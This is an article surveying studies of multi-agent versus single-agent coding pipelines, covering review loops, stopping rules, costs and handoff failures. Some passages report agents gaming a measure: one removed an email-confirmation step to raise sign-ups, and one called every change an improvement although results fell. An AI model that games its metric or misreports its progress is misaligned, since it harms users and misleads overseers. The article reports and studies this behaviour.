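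Pressure can't explain the worst result, though. The second reviewer in the last row didn't know about the first review, so it was under no more pressure than the first reviewer. The score fell because Song pooled the two lists, which nearly doubled the false positives and counted repeated findings against precision. Without the duplicates, the single review's lead over the question-and-answer version shrinks from about 7 points to about 4, by a rough calculation from the averages. A single review still has the higher F1, but the longer list might be better for a pipeline that can check findings easily.

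The most serious doubt about the parent experiment concerned reviews in the original session, and the follow-up has none. Song ran new fresh-session reviews as the baseline, with Korean prompts throughout and a better matching program. However, the follow-up still cites figures from the first version of the parent paper as proof that separate sessions help, and Song's revision of the parent no longer supports that. The follow-up also reuses the parent's planted errors and its rule that any other finding is a false positive. That rule hurts longer lists most, since some of the extra findings may be real. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found no real errors among them.

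Nobody revised the work between rounds, either, so Song's result doesn't show that reviewing revised code is useless. It is a good reason not to review unchanged code a second time and merge the findings. Song suggests running three independent reviews and keeping only findings that at least two of them report. This scored 39.3%, slightly better than 37.6%, but took three times as much reviewing.

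### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit, like the five revisions that ExecCritic allows. Kiecker and colleagues' results suggest that three or four revisions are usually enough when the loop runs the code. *Does Fixing Break Security?* proposes stopping when the pass rate has risen by less than half a point in each of two consecutive rounds. Both rules save money, but they don't prevent a revision from making good work worse.

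Tang and colleagues' FixAudit keeps every version of a program that passes the public tests and submits the one that also passes the most of the valid tests it generated, so it can return to an earlier version. The base model solved 13.4% of the problems in a single attempt. FixAudit solved 30.0% after one cycle of testing and repair and 34.7% after five, so the four extra cycles added 4.7 percentage points.

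Park and Choi's experiment shows what happens when the judge of progress is unreliable. An agent had six rounds to edit a website so that more simulated visitors would sign up. After each round, an evaluator decided whether to keep the change or restore the previous version. The evaluator was the agent itself, a stronger model that read every change, or the measured number of sign-ups. The site started at 33 sign-ups, and each figure averages three runs:

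| Who decided | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 100 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 113 | 113 |

In one run, sign-ups rose to 104 after the agent cut unnecessary steps and rewrote the headline, then fell to 91 after it added customer quotes and a form to the front page. The agent had called each change an improvement, so a log of that run would list six improvements in a row.

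The stronger model was a better judge but still rejected more than a third of the real improvements. In the version that relied on measured sign-ups, the score could not fall, because the agent undid any change that didn't raise it. Its steady final score is partly a result of that rule. When the agent received only the verdict and not the sign-up figures, it did almost as well (110), which suggests that the benefit came from the decision to keep or undo each change. In an earlier version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the site, and the choice of evaluator made no clear difference to the final result.

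A coding pipeline can also require evidence before an individual objection triggers a revision. Farrag tested a filter from Jin and Chen's study that runs the reviewer's proposed fix alongside the original program. It dismisses the objection if the two behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original passes. The filter cut false alarms on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false approvals rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Repeating the review may also help, since 28 of 167 false rejections became approvals when the same reviewer judged the program again.

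A reviewer that can run code won't necessarily test its objection. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. It rejected 18% of the correct programs. Before anyone edits the code, a pipeline should run the original program on the input that the reviewer says will break it.

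An outside measure also detects only the effects it counts. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users. Measured sign-ups rose, so that version of the loop kept the change. The stronger model rejected the same kind of edit because it would add unverified accounts.

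## Do whole pipelines outperform a single agent?

When a pipeline and a single agent share a model and tools, their scores on coding tasks tend to be close, and some pipelines do far worse. Pipelines score higher in some experiments, mostly when the model is weak or when the single agent stops before finishing the work.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A pipeline usually differs from a single agent in more than the number of agents. A comparison can credit the division of labour only if both sides have the same:

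- model, in the same version and with the same amount of reasoning;
- tools, including permission to run code;
- token budget, because a single agent with three times the tokens could also check its work more often;
- number of attempts.

If a single agent solves a task half the time, three independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. A pipeline that writes three candidates and has a tester choose among them should therefore be compared with a single agent that also gets three attempts and the same way of choosing. Chance also affects results on larger projects. Zeng and colleagues had a developer agent and a tester agent build the same 50 Python packages three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three runs met 796 of the requirements, but for another 526 only one of the three runs succeeded.

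Many comparisons keep only the model the same across frameworks. Yin and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks on DeepSeek-V3.1. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues, the two multi-agent frameworks fixed 3% and 10%, while four of the single-agent frameworks fixed between 49% and 54%. But each framework kept its default tools, and the multi-agent ones had no tool for producing a patch in the required format. GPTSwarm, which the study counts as single-agent, also lacked one and fixed only 5%. The missing tool therefore explains the gap better than the number of agents does.

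The multi-agent frameworks also did worse on the study's other two tasks, which didn't require patches. They found 44% and 57% of the flaws in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), compared with 59% to 78% for the single-agent frameworks. Both multi-agent frameworks scored 0.36 for quality when building small programs from a description, while the single-agent frameworks scored 0.39 to 0.47. However, one single-agent framework, SE-Agent, fell from 0.46 to 0.15 after two more passes over its work.

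The quality scores come from ChatDev's own evaluation script, which multiplies scores for completeness, executability and consistency. Zeng and colleagues point out that such measures check little. Code often counts as complete if it has no leftover placeholders such as "TODO", executable if it runs without crashing, and consistent if its text resembles the text of the request. A program could score well on all three and still do the wrong thing. This also weakens the early evidence for pipelines, since ChatDev's first results relied on the same kind of measure.

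### Four closer comparisons

Four studies came closer to changing only the division of labour.

*Single-Agent versus Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Automated Programming* (Yu, Alégroth and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with a team of a problem analyser, a solution designer, a code executor and a verifier. Both attempted 133 programming exercises from LeetCode in each of three runs.

Zeng and colleagues first tried ChatDev and MetaGPT as published and found that their rigid tools limited the agents, which couldn't, for example, freely run shell commands to set up a project. So the researchers rebuilt the division of labour on top of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and gave every version its tools. The three versions were a single agent, a developer followed by a tester, and a designer followed by a developer and a tester. Each had to build a package from a list of requirements.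 A language model then judged whether the package met each requirement, with the help of results from the original project's tests, which another agent had adapted to the new code. The model's judgments matched those of human experts on 76% to 84% of the requirements in a sample, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another.

*An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026) is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. It compares a single agent, a sequence of agents and a hierarchy under a supervisor agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4 to write unit tests.

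*The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation* (Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to write READMEs for 180 software projects. The single agent was really one prompt containing relevant parts of the code. The pipeline had a profiler, a planner, two writers, a reviewer and an aggregator.

| Study and measure | Single agent | Pipeline | Spending or time |
|---|---|---|---|
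| Yu: exercises solved | 98.5% | 97.7% | Pipeline took four times as long |
| Zeng: requirements met | 45.7% | 49.5% with a tester, 27.7% with a designer and a tester | $6.58 per project alone, $6.64 with a tester, $5.36 with both |
| Agha and Miqdad: tasks completed | 81.1% | 92.2% in sequence, 54.4% under a supervisor | Similar for the sequence, almost four times as much under a supervisor |
| Saleh: similarity to the original file (0 to 1) | 0.201 | 0.196 | Pipeline used seven times the tokens |

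In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the pipeline and the single agent differed by one solved exercise out of 133. The single agent solved nearly all of them, so no pipeline could have beaten it by more than two. The pipeline's code was slightly simpler and 3.6% shorter.

Agha and Miqdad found the clearest win for a pipeline. Their sequence of agents completed 83 of 90 runs, while the single agent completed 73. But the 90 runs were three attempts at each of 30 tasks, so they aren't all independent, and the gap would be only moderately convincing even if they were. Agha and Miqdad also warn that they used one model and one benchmark and didn't optimise the prompts for each arrangement.

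Similarity to the original file probably understates how well Saleh and colleagues' pipeline performed. In a manual check of 20 projects, its files covered 70% of the commonly recommended sections, compared with 49% for the single prompt. Some of that advantage may come from the planner, which turned a list of common sections into instructions for each writer. If so, this is another case where a procedure helped more than a role.

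### How an extra step can hurt

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, adding a designer cut the share of requirements met from 49.5% to 27.7%. The developer still had the original requirements, but the researchers suspect it followed the design even where the two differed. The planner in the leave-page crew caused the same kind of failure by leaving out public holidays, though there the programmer never saw the original request.

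The other studies have similar weak points. Agha and Miqdad traced every failure of their hierarchical version to the supervisor, which all the information had to pass through. Saleh and colleagues replaced their planner's output with a plan written by a human developer and left the writers, reviewer and aggregator alone. On 20 projects, a language-model judge then gave the files 8.60 out of 10, up from 7.55, and similarity to the original files was also higher than for either automatic version. (The judge rated the human-written originals at only 7.36, so its taste may not match a developer's.)

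So an agent that rewrites the task for the others needs to get it right, because later agents seem to correct its mistakes only rarely. A tester at the end of the pipeline is less risky, because if it misses a bug, the code is no worse than before. It can still do harm if its tests are wrong and lead to changes that break working code.

### Whether the single agent stops too soon

The averages for Zeng and colleagues' developer and tester hide a disagreement between the two models:

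| Requirements met | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.5% | 43.0% |
| Developer, then tester | 45.5% | 53.5% |
| Designer, developer, then tester | 22.6% | 32.8% |

Adding a tester raised Pro's score by 10.5 points and lowered Flash's by 3. Working alone, Pro used 80 of its 200 permitted steps and wrote 209 lines of code per project, while Flash used 153 steps and wrote 533 lines. The researchers suggest that Pro tends to declare the work finished too early. They also suggest that the single agent tested too soon, from about step 12 compared with about step 28 in the pipeline, which may have drawn it into fixing details while it neglected the rest of the requirements. The step counts fit the second explanation better, because Pro's pipeline took 77 steps, about as many as Pro alone, but wrote 328 lines.

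A larger study supports the idea that stopping early matters. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared a single agent in Codex with a main agent that could start up to 20 parallel subagents. Each task was to build a whole program or library, which hidden tests then scored. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides only a written specification, while ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run on any input and compare with its own version.

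The code was scored at regular intervals during each run, so the two arrangements could be compared after equal time and at equal cost. Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. On ProgramBench, the gain stayed small across three generations of OpenAI's Sol models, and a smaller experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave similar results.

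The gain was larger on ProgramBench's hard tasks. One of these, atlas, is to rebuild a database tool. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its own checks passed, at 47% of the hidden tests, while the version with subagents reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% without subagents when the researchers added a short instruction to try out the whole original program before starting, record what it does, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

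So on this task the subagents mostly did checking that the single agent could have done itself. Newer models do more of this checking without being reminded. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% of the atlas tests, and adding subagents raised that by only 2 percentage points.

The extra instruction needs something to check against, and most real projects have no finished copy of the program they are building. This may be why the subagents' gain on NL2Repo wasn't concentrated on the hard tasks.

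Lyu and colleagues also prevented both arrangements from stopping early on three hard tasks, telling the agents to continue until a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time ran out. The version with subagents overtook the single agent late in the run, even at equal cost, except where its code broke. The single agent had got stuck making small edits to the same code. When the researchers handed that code to a series of new sessions, each with an empty conversation, the new sessions made faster early progress than the single agent's resumed session on all three tasks.

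This is evidence that a fresh context helps an agent write code, but not that it helps an agent review code. None of the subagents had a fixed role such as reviewer. The main agent decided how to split the work, and in the long runs the researchers told it to give each subagent its own part of the program. The study is therefore a good test of parallel work on large programs, but it doesn't measure whether a separate reviewer is less lenient than the agent that wrote the code.

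### Strong models gain less

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, whose standard version had three working agents:

- *independent*: the agents work separately and another step joins their answers together;
- *centralised*: a coordinating agent hands out work and collects the results over several rounds;
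- *decentralised*: the agents debate with each other;
- *hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages.

On 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the single agent resolved 52.2% on average across nine models. The hybrid team resolved 51.1%, the centralised team 50.6%, the decentralised team 49.4% and the independent team 44.4%. The small overall losses conceal large effects in both directions, which appear when the models are grouped by how well they did alone:

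| Models | Single | Hybrid | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that resolved 5% to 40% alone | 20.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Six that resolved 50% to 80% alone | 68.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 48.3% |

On average, every kind of team helped the weak models and hurt the strong ones. Grouping models by their solo scores exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because a model that was lucky when working alone is counted as strong and then seems to get worse in a team. With 20 tasks, each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way, but luck probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, resolved 70% of the tasks alone and between 30% and 55% in the four teams.

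Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The break-even formula for review loops follows the same logic, since a strong coder leaves reviewers fewer errors to fix and more correct code to break. But the statistical support for an exact threshold is weak. In their regression, the p-value for this ceiling rises from 0.004 in the simple analysis to 0.105 when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. They call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the regression term that remains significant shows only that teams score higher on work where single agents also score higher.

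The type of task mattered more than the threshold. On financial research questions, centralised teams scored 0.631 and single agents 0.349. Separate agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On a Minecraft crafting task, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps, while the team assigned separate agents to unnecessary research and inventory checks.

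It isn't clear which of these software development resembles. Kim and colleagues class SWE-bench as fairly easy to divide and attribute the losses to the strength of single agents. Lyu and colleagues argue that fixing an issue usually means changing a few lines in one place, which leaves little work to divide. If Lyu and colleagues are right, a pipeline is more likely to help with writing a whole program than with fixing a bug, though the gain on random tasks was small even for whole programs.

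Kim and colleagues state that they matched the total number of steps, but the limits in their appendix are 10 steps for a single agent and 45 for a centralised team (three agents, five rounds, three steps each). If the coding tasks used these limits, the teams lost despite being allowed more steps, which makes the result for strong models more convincing.

Their formula for choosing an arrangement picked the best one in 87% of the held-out cases from the original experiments. But for three newer models on a web research benchmark, it recommended the hybrid team each time, and that team was never the best.

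### Agyn's result on SWE-bench Verified

Agyn, an open-source platform for building teams of agents, had a more favourable result. Its team, including a coordinator, a researcher, an implementer and a reviewer, resolved 72.2% of SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. Agyn's developers ran the evaluation themselves, but they had built the team for production use and hadn't tuned it to the benchmark, which counts in its favour.

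Agyn's developers compared the team with single agents that used "comparable" language models. The exact model, tools, prompts and token budget may therefore have differed, and such differences can change scores by several points. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, four single-agent frameworks with the same DeepSeek model and step limit scored between 49% and 54% on SWE-bench Lite. To attribute Agyn's score to the team, the developers would need to run a single agent with Agyn's model, tools and budget.

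ExecCritic comes closer to this because it kept the repair agent the same while changing the source of the tests. A good separate tester added about four points, but the comparison didn't match compute.

### One agent playing every role

In theory, a single agent that switches between role prompts can reproduce a same-model pipeline, as long as every role sees the whole history. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, which contains the proof, also tests this with GPT-4o mini on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The pipelines came from AFlow, a program that searches for a good sequence of prompts and steps, and from OneFlow, the paper's own version, which also tries to keep costs low. Each figure is an average over three runs:

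| How GPT-4o mini worked | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| AFlow's steps, separate agents | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| AFlow's steps, one agent | 91.1% | 78.8% |
| OneFlow's steps, separate agents | 91.6% | 81.1% |
| OneFlow's steps, one agent | 92.1% | 81.4% |

One agent doing all the steps did as well as several agents dividing them. The steps seem to have helped on MBPP, where the workflows scored 6 to 9 points higher than a direct answer, but even that benefit is uncertain because the comparison was unfair. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, spent 20 rounds improving each workflow on a sample of the benchmark, while the direct prompt had no such tuning.

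Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, found much the same in code review. They compared Hydra Reviewer, in which 18 agents each look for one kind of problem, such as poor security or performance, and another step merges their comments, with a single agent given all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. They also built and compared a single agent with every analysis tool and a team whose agents had one tool each and passed control among themselves. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, and the single agents did about as well as the teams or better, both in commenting on code and in revising it. Language models judged the comments for qualities such as clarity, relevance and accuracy, so the results don't show how many real bugs either version would catch.

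The equivalence proof doesn't cover a reviewer with a fresh context, because the pipeline hides part of the history from it. One experiment did test hidden history, using the small open model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval. When each agent ran as a separate call and saw only what the workflow passed to it, AFlow's steps scored 86.8%, compared with 90.5% in one continuous conversation. For OneFlow's steps, the scores were 87.0% and 87.4%. Hiding the history therefore didn't produce more correct programs and may have produced slightly fewer. But the workflows came from an automatic search for high scores at reasonable cost and weren't designed to keep the author's arguments from a reviewer. The test also measured only the final program, so it can't show whether the reviewer's false approval rate changed.

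### Model or pipeline?

Changing the model usually matters more than adding agents. The cleanest comparison uses the three sizes of GPT-5, which OpenAI released together, on Kim and colleagues' SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Single agent | Average of the four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 70% |

Switching a single agent from GPT-5 nano to the full GPT-5 raised its score by 60 points. No team using a smaller model matched the next larger model working alone, although the best nano team came within one task of GPT-5 mini. The same was true of Gemini 2.5. Pro resolved 70% of tasks alone, while the best Flash team resolved 45%, less than Flash alone.

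Upgrading the model can raise scores more than adding agents. In Lyu and colleagues' atlas task, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol raised the single agent's score by 41 points, while adding subagents to the older model raised it by 30, so the newer model working alone beat the older model's whole team. Agyn's 72.2% is below the 81.5% that GPT-5.6 reached without a separate tester in the ExecCritic experiments, but GPT-5.6 is newer than Agyn's model, which may account for the entire gap. It would also be misleading to credit a pipeline with a gain that came from running it on a newer model.

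When two models are about equally good, the workflow can matter as much as the choice between them. In the MBPP experiment, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku in AFlow's pipeline raised the score from 78.8% to 83.6%, a slightly smaller gain than the workflow had produced over a direct answer. A pipeline that mixed the two models scored 80.0%, less than using Haiku throughout. On HumanEval, the mixed pipeline scored lower than either single-model pipeline.

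A badly chosen pipeline can also lower performance by more than a better model raises it. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32.8% of the requirements in a pipeline with a designer, developer and tester, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash met 48.5% on its own.

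## What do the extra agents cost, and when are they worth it?

A multi-agent pipeline usually costs several times as much as a single agent on the same model, and in one well-documented case it cost over twenty times as much. The expense can be worthwhile when one agent can't finish the job reliably and the extra agents check the running program. On work the model already gets right, the extra agents mostly add cost.

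### Paying to read the same text again

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software sends it the whole context again at every step of an agent's work. Providers charge for that input each time, so the cost grows much faster than the conversation does.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 2,000 tokens at each step. At its 50th step, the context is 108,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.95 million tokens in total.

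Splitting the work between agents can lower or raise the cost. Two agents that each take 25 steps from their own short context read 1.7 million tokens in total. But if the second agent needs 20 more steps to learn what the first already knew, the total rises to 3.28 million. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, which narrows the differences in cost. Even with that discount, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that reading accounts for most of the cost of agentic coding. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements of eight models on 500 SWE-bench tasks, in which agents read more than 150 tokens for every token they wrote.

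In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) logged every model call while ChatDev built 30 small programs with GPT-5. The dialogue between the programmer and reviewer agents used 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the first draft of the code used 8.6%. About half of the review tokens were input, because the two agents kept passing the full code back and forth.

Only 12 of the 30 runs included a testing stage, in which ChatDev runs the program to look for faults. So most of the money went on two agents discussing code, the kind of checking with the weakest evidence behind it. But Salim and Khatoonabadi didn't measure whether the programs got better during review, so their figures show where the tokens went, not how many ChatDev wasted.

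### How many times more than one agent?

Published estimates of how many more tokens multi-agent systems use vary widely, partly because they compare different things. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, a figure quoted in the forum post *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*. Anthropic also reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, so the multi-agent systems used a little under four times as many as a single agent.

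*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) compared popular multi-agent frameworks with single agents on seven datasets and found that the frameworks processed 4 to 220 times as many input tokens. Even on the generous assumption that agents could reuse each other's text without processing it again, the frameworks generated 2 to 12 times as many output tokens.

Kim and colleagues report token budgets for their four kinds of team that are 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's. These multiples exactly match the ratios of turns (7.2 for a single agent and 44.3 for the hybrid team, for example), and the paper also states that every system had the same total of reasoning tokens, so the multiples are better read as comparing numbers of turns. The paper's figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that teams used about 1.3 to 4.8 times as many tokens per attempt as a single agent. These three accounts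 of token use can't all be right, but both sets of multiples rank the hybrid team highest and the independent team lowest.

| Comparison with a single agent | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Popular frameworks, seven datasets (*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*) | 4–220 times the input tokens |
| Anthropic's figures for agents in general, June 2025 | About 4 times the tokens |
| Four kinds of team, six benchmarks (Kim and colleagues) | 1.6–6.2 times the turns |
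| Parallel subagents in Codex, whole programs (Lyu and colleagues) | 2.6–3.8 times the cost |
| Planner, generator and evaluator, one game maker (Anthropic) | Over 20 times the cost |

A single agent with the same budget might do just as well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems with equal budgets of thinking tokens, and the single agents performed better. Those tasks involved chaining facts together, not writing code, but the Codex experiments by Lyu and colleagues had similar results for most programs.

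### Larger teams

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size from 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. They kept the roles and prompts the same, and every agent ran on a Kimi model from Moonshot. Tokens *per agent* fell as the team grew to about eight agents, which they call the efficient size, and then rose.

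Cost per agent is an odd measure of efficiency, because users pay for the total. If one agent used a million tokens and eight agents used four million, the cost per agent would halve while the bill quadrupled. In the experiment, the total rose with team size throughout, so one agent was always the cheapest option. The curves are evidence that the cost per agent climbs once a team passes roughly eight members, but they don't measure the quality of the applications, so they don't show that eight agents build a better shop than one.

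Communication is the most likely reason for the increase. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and 496 for 32. The usual remedy is to route messages through a coordinator. Wu and colleagues built a team this way, and it matched comparable frameworks on quality and token use but took longer to finish.

### What agents lose at a handoff

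Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, searched traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did, for failures like the leave-page crew's missing holidays. Human annotators studied about 150 traces from systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT and identified 14 failure modes, refining the definitions until they agreed closely on how to label the same trace (a kappa of 0.88). Cemri and colleagues then checked a language model's labels against the human ones and used the model to label many more traces.

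| Category | Share of labelled failures | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Ignoring part of the task, repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task |
| Verification | About 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

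Verification failures were split fairly evenly among three types: stopping too early (about 6% of all labelled failures), missing or incomplete checks (about 8%), and incorrect checks (about 9%). So in many cases the pipeline had a checking step, but it either didn't test for the fault or failed to detect it.

Better reviewers might fix more than a quarter of the problems, because the shares count labels and one run can have several. For example, a run might drift off its task and then also pass a poor check. A good final test would stop that run's output whatever had gone wrong earlier. Some of the 14 failure modes also occur in single agents, which can repeat steps or ignore part of their instructions. Without single-agent traces for comparison, the taxonomy can't show how many of these failures the extra agents caused.

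Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. On a set of small programming projects, it succeeded 25.0% of the time as published, 34.4% with clearer role prompts, and 40.6% with a new structure that repeated the work until a senior agent was satisfied with the reviews. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32 projects, so the two repairs differed by only two projects. Both probably helped, but ChatDev still failed most of the time.

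Giving each agent a private context changes which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) maps failures among such agents onto the earlier list of failure modes. Three of those modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, no longer apply because they require a shared process. But an agent may now never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or it may delegate work and then fail to use the result.

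A coordinator can also make agents less likely to overlook something already established. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents did this in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and centralised teams in 8.3%. But coordination errors, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, were more common in hybrid teams, where agents also talked among themselves, than in centralised ones (12.4% versus 1.8%).

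### Cognition's rule that one agent writes

Cognition was at first one of the strongest critics of multi-agent coding. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a main agent that splits the work of cloning the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine the two pieces.

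Copying the original request to both subagents reduces misunderstanding, and giving them the full history of earlier decisions reduces it further. But they still can't see each other's work in progress, so their choices on the many small details nobody specified, such as the drawing style, may clash.

The leave page could fail in the same way. Suppose one agent writes `working_days` to count both dates, while another labels the second date on the booking form "back at work on". Each part is sensible and might pass its own tests, but together they would deduct one day too many from every employee's leave.

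In June 2025, Yan therefore advised using a single agent in one continuous thread, with a separate model to compress the history when the thread grew too long. Claude Code had subagents at the time, but Yan points out that they usually only answered questions and never wrote code alongside the main agent. Cognition held the same position in September, when *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) still listed clashing styles and duplicated code among the results of working in parallel.

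In April 2026 Yan revised the rule. The setups that worked at Cognition were ones where "multiple agents contribute intelligence to a task while writes stay single-threaded". Devin Review is one example, although it starts with a clean context, contrary to the 2025 advice to share everything. The two positions are compatible if the advice was really about actions, because the writing agent can discard a reviewer's mistaken comment, whereas somebody has to reconcile a second writer's mistaken code with the rest.

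Another arrangement, which Yan calls the "smart friend", lets a cheap, fast model query a stronger one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this with its own SWE-1.5 model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when to send a query and what to put in it. The arrangement worked better with two strong models, Claude and GPT, each handling the subtasks it was best at. Yan reports "real gains" in the hardest cases but gives no figures.

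The smart friend is also an example of why it is hard to make a pipeline cheaper without risking lost information. Cognition found it best to send the stronger model a copy of the main agent's entire context, since a selection might leave out something important, but the most expensive model then has to read everything.

For larger jobs, a manager Devin now splits the work among child Devins that write code, so Cognition no longer applies the single-writer rule to the whole project. The manager is supposed to keep the pieces from conflicting. Yan admits that this took more work than expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and they wrote those instructions as if the child agents had the same context they did.

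Yan calls free-form swarms, in which agents negotiate with one another without a manager, "mostly a distraction". Other developers have used many agents to build large projects, including a 200,000-line web browser and a 100,000-line C compiler. Yan objects that these projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. For example, a test suite can check whether a compiler compiles programs correctly, but there is no test suite for whether a leave page suits the personnel department.

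Cognition offers no controlled comparison for this. The Codex experiments suggest that parallel writing isn't always destructive, but it usually didn't beat a single agent at equal cost.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 account of a pipeline's costs and benefits is the most detailed. Engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran ran the experiment, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*.

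Rajasekaran started with web page design. A generator built a page, and an evaluator opened it in a browser, scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the generator refined a dark landing page for nine rounds, then replaced it in the tenth with a 3D gallery that visitors could walk through.

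Scores generally rose across rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last. The pages were already noticeably better than the unprompted baseline in the first round, before the evaluator had given any feedback. Both agents had the four criteria in their prompts, so some of the benefit came from writing down what good design means, which doesn't require a second agent.

The pipeline for whole applications had three agents:

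- The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoided technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
- The generator built one feature at a time and checked its own work before handing it over.
- The evaluator used the running application as a user would, clicking through it in a browser and also testing its server and database. It scored each feature on several criteria, and a low score on any one of them sent the feature back.

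Before writing any code for a feature, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator challenged the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. For the game maker's level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. Setting the criteria before the code exists is a strong defence against a tester that takes its expected answers from the code. It doesn't protect against an error in the specification, which both agents read.

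Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the pipeline, both running Claude Opus 4.5. According to a summary on a personal blog, *anthropic agent harness design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The pipeline took six hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much.

The single agent's application looked reasonable, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, the keyboard did nothing because the code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The pipeline's version had smaller faults, such as a character that could overlap a platform and a wall too high to jump. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes some of the faults the evaluator found during the run. One, which the unit tests had missed, was in the order of the server's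 routes, the rules that match web addresses to functions. Prabaker, who also works at Anthropic, presents the run as an expensive experiment, not a sensible default.

At first, the evaluator dismissed real faults it had found, tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs, finding verdicts that a person would have disputed and changing the prompt. The $200 doesn't include the cost of this work. Even after these changes, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

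Rajasekaran then tried to make the pipeline cheaper. Radical cuts lowered the quality, so the next attempt removed one part at a time. An earlier pipeline had needed fresh sessions because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to hurry as its context filled up. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so Rajasekaran had already dropped the fresh sessions. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the work into single features and had the evaluator check the application after the build instead of after every feature. The planner stayed because the generator built a smaller application without it.

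The evaluator's usefulness depended on how difficult the work was for the model. With Opus 4.5, the builds were close to the limit of what the model could do alone, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably, and for that work the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead", though it still helped on the parts that remained difficult.

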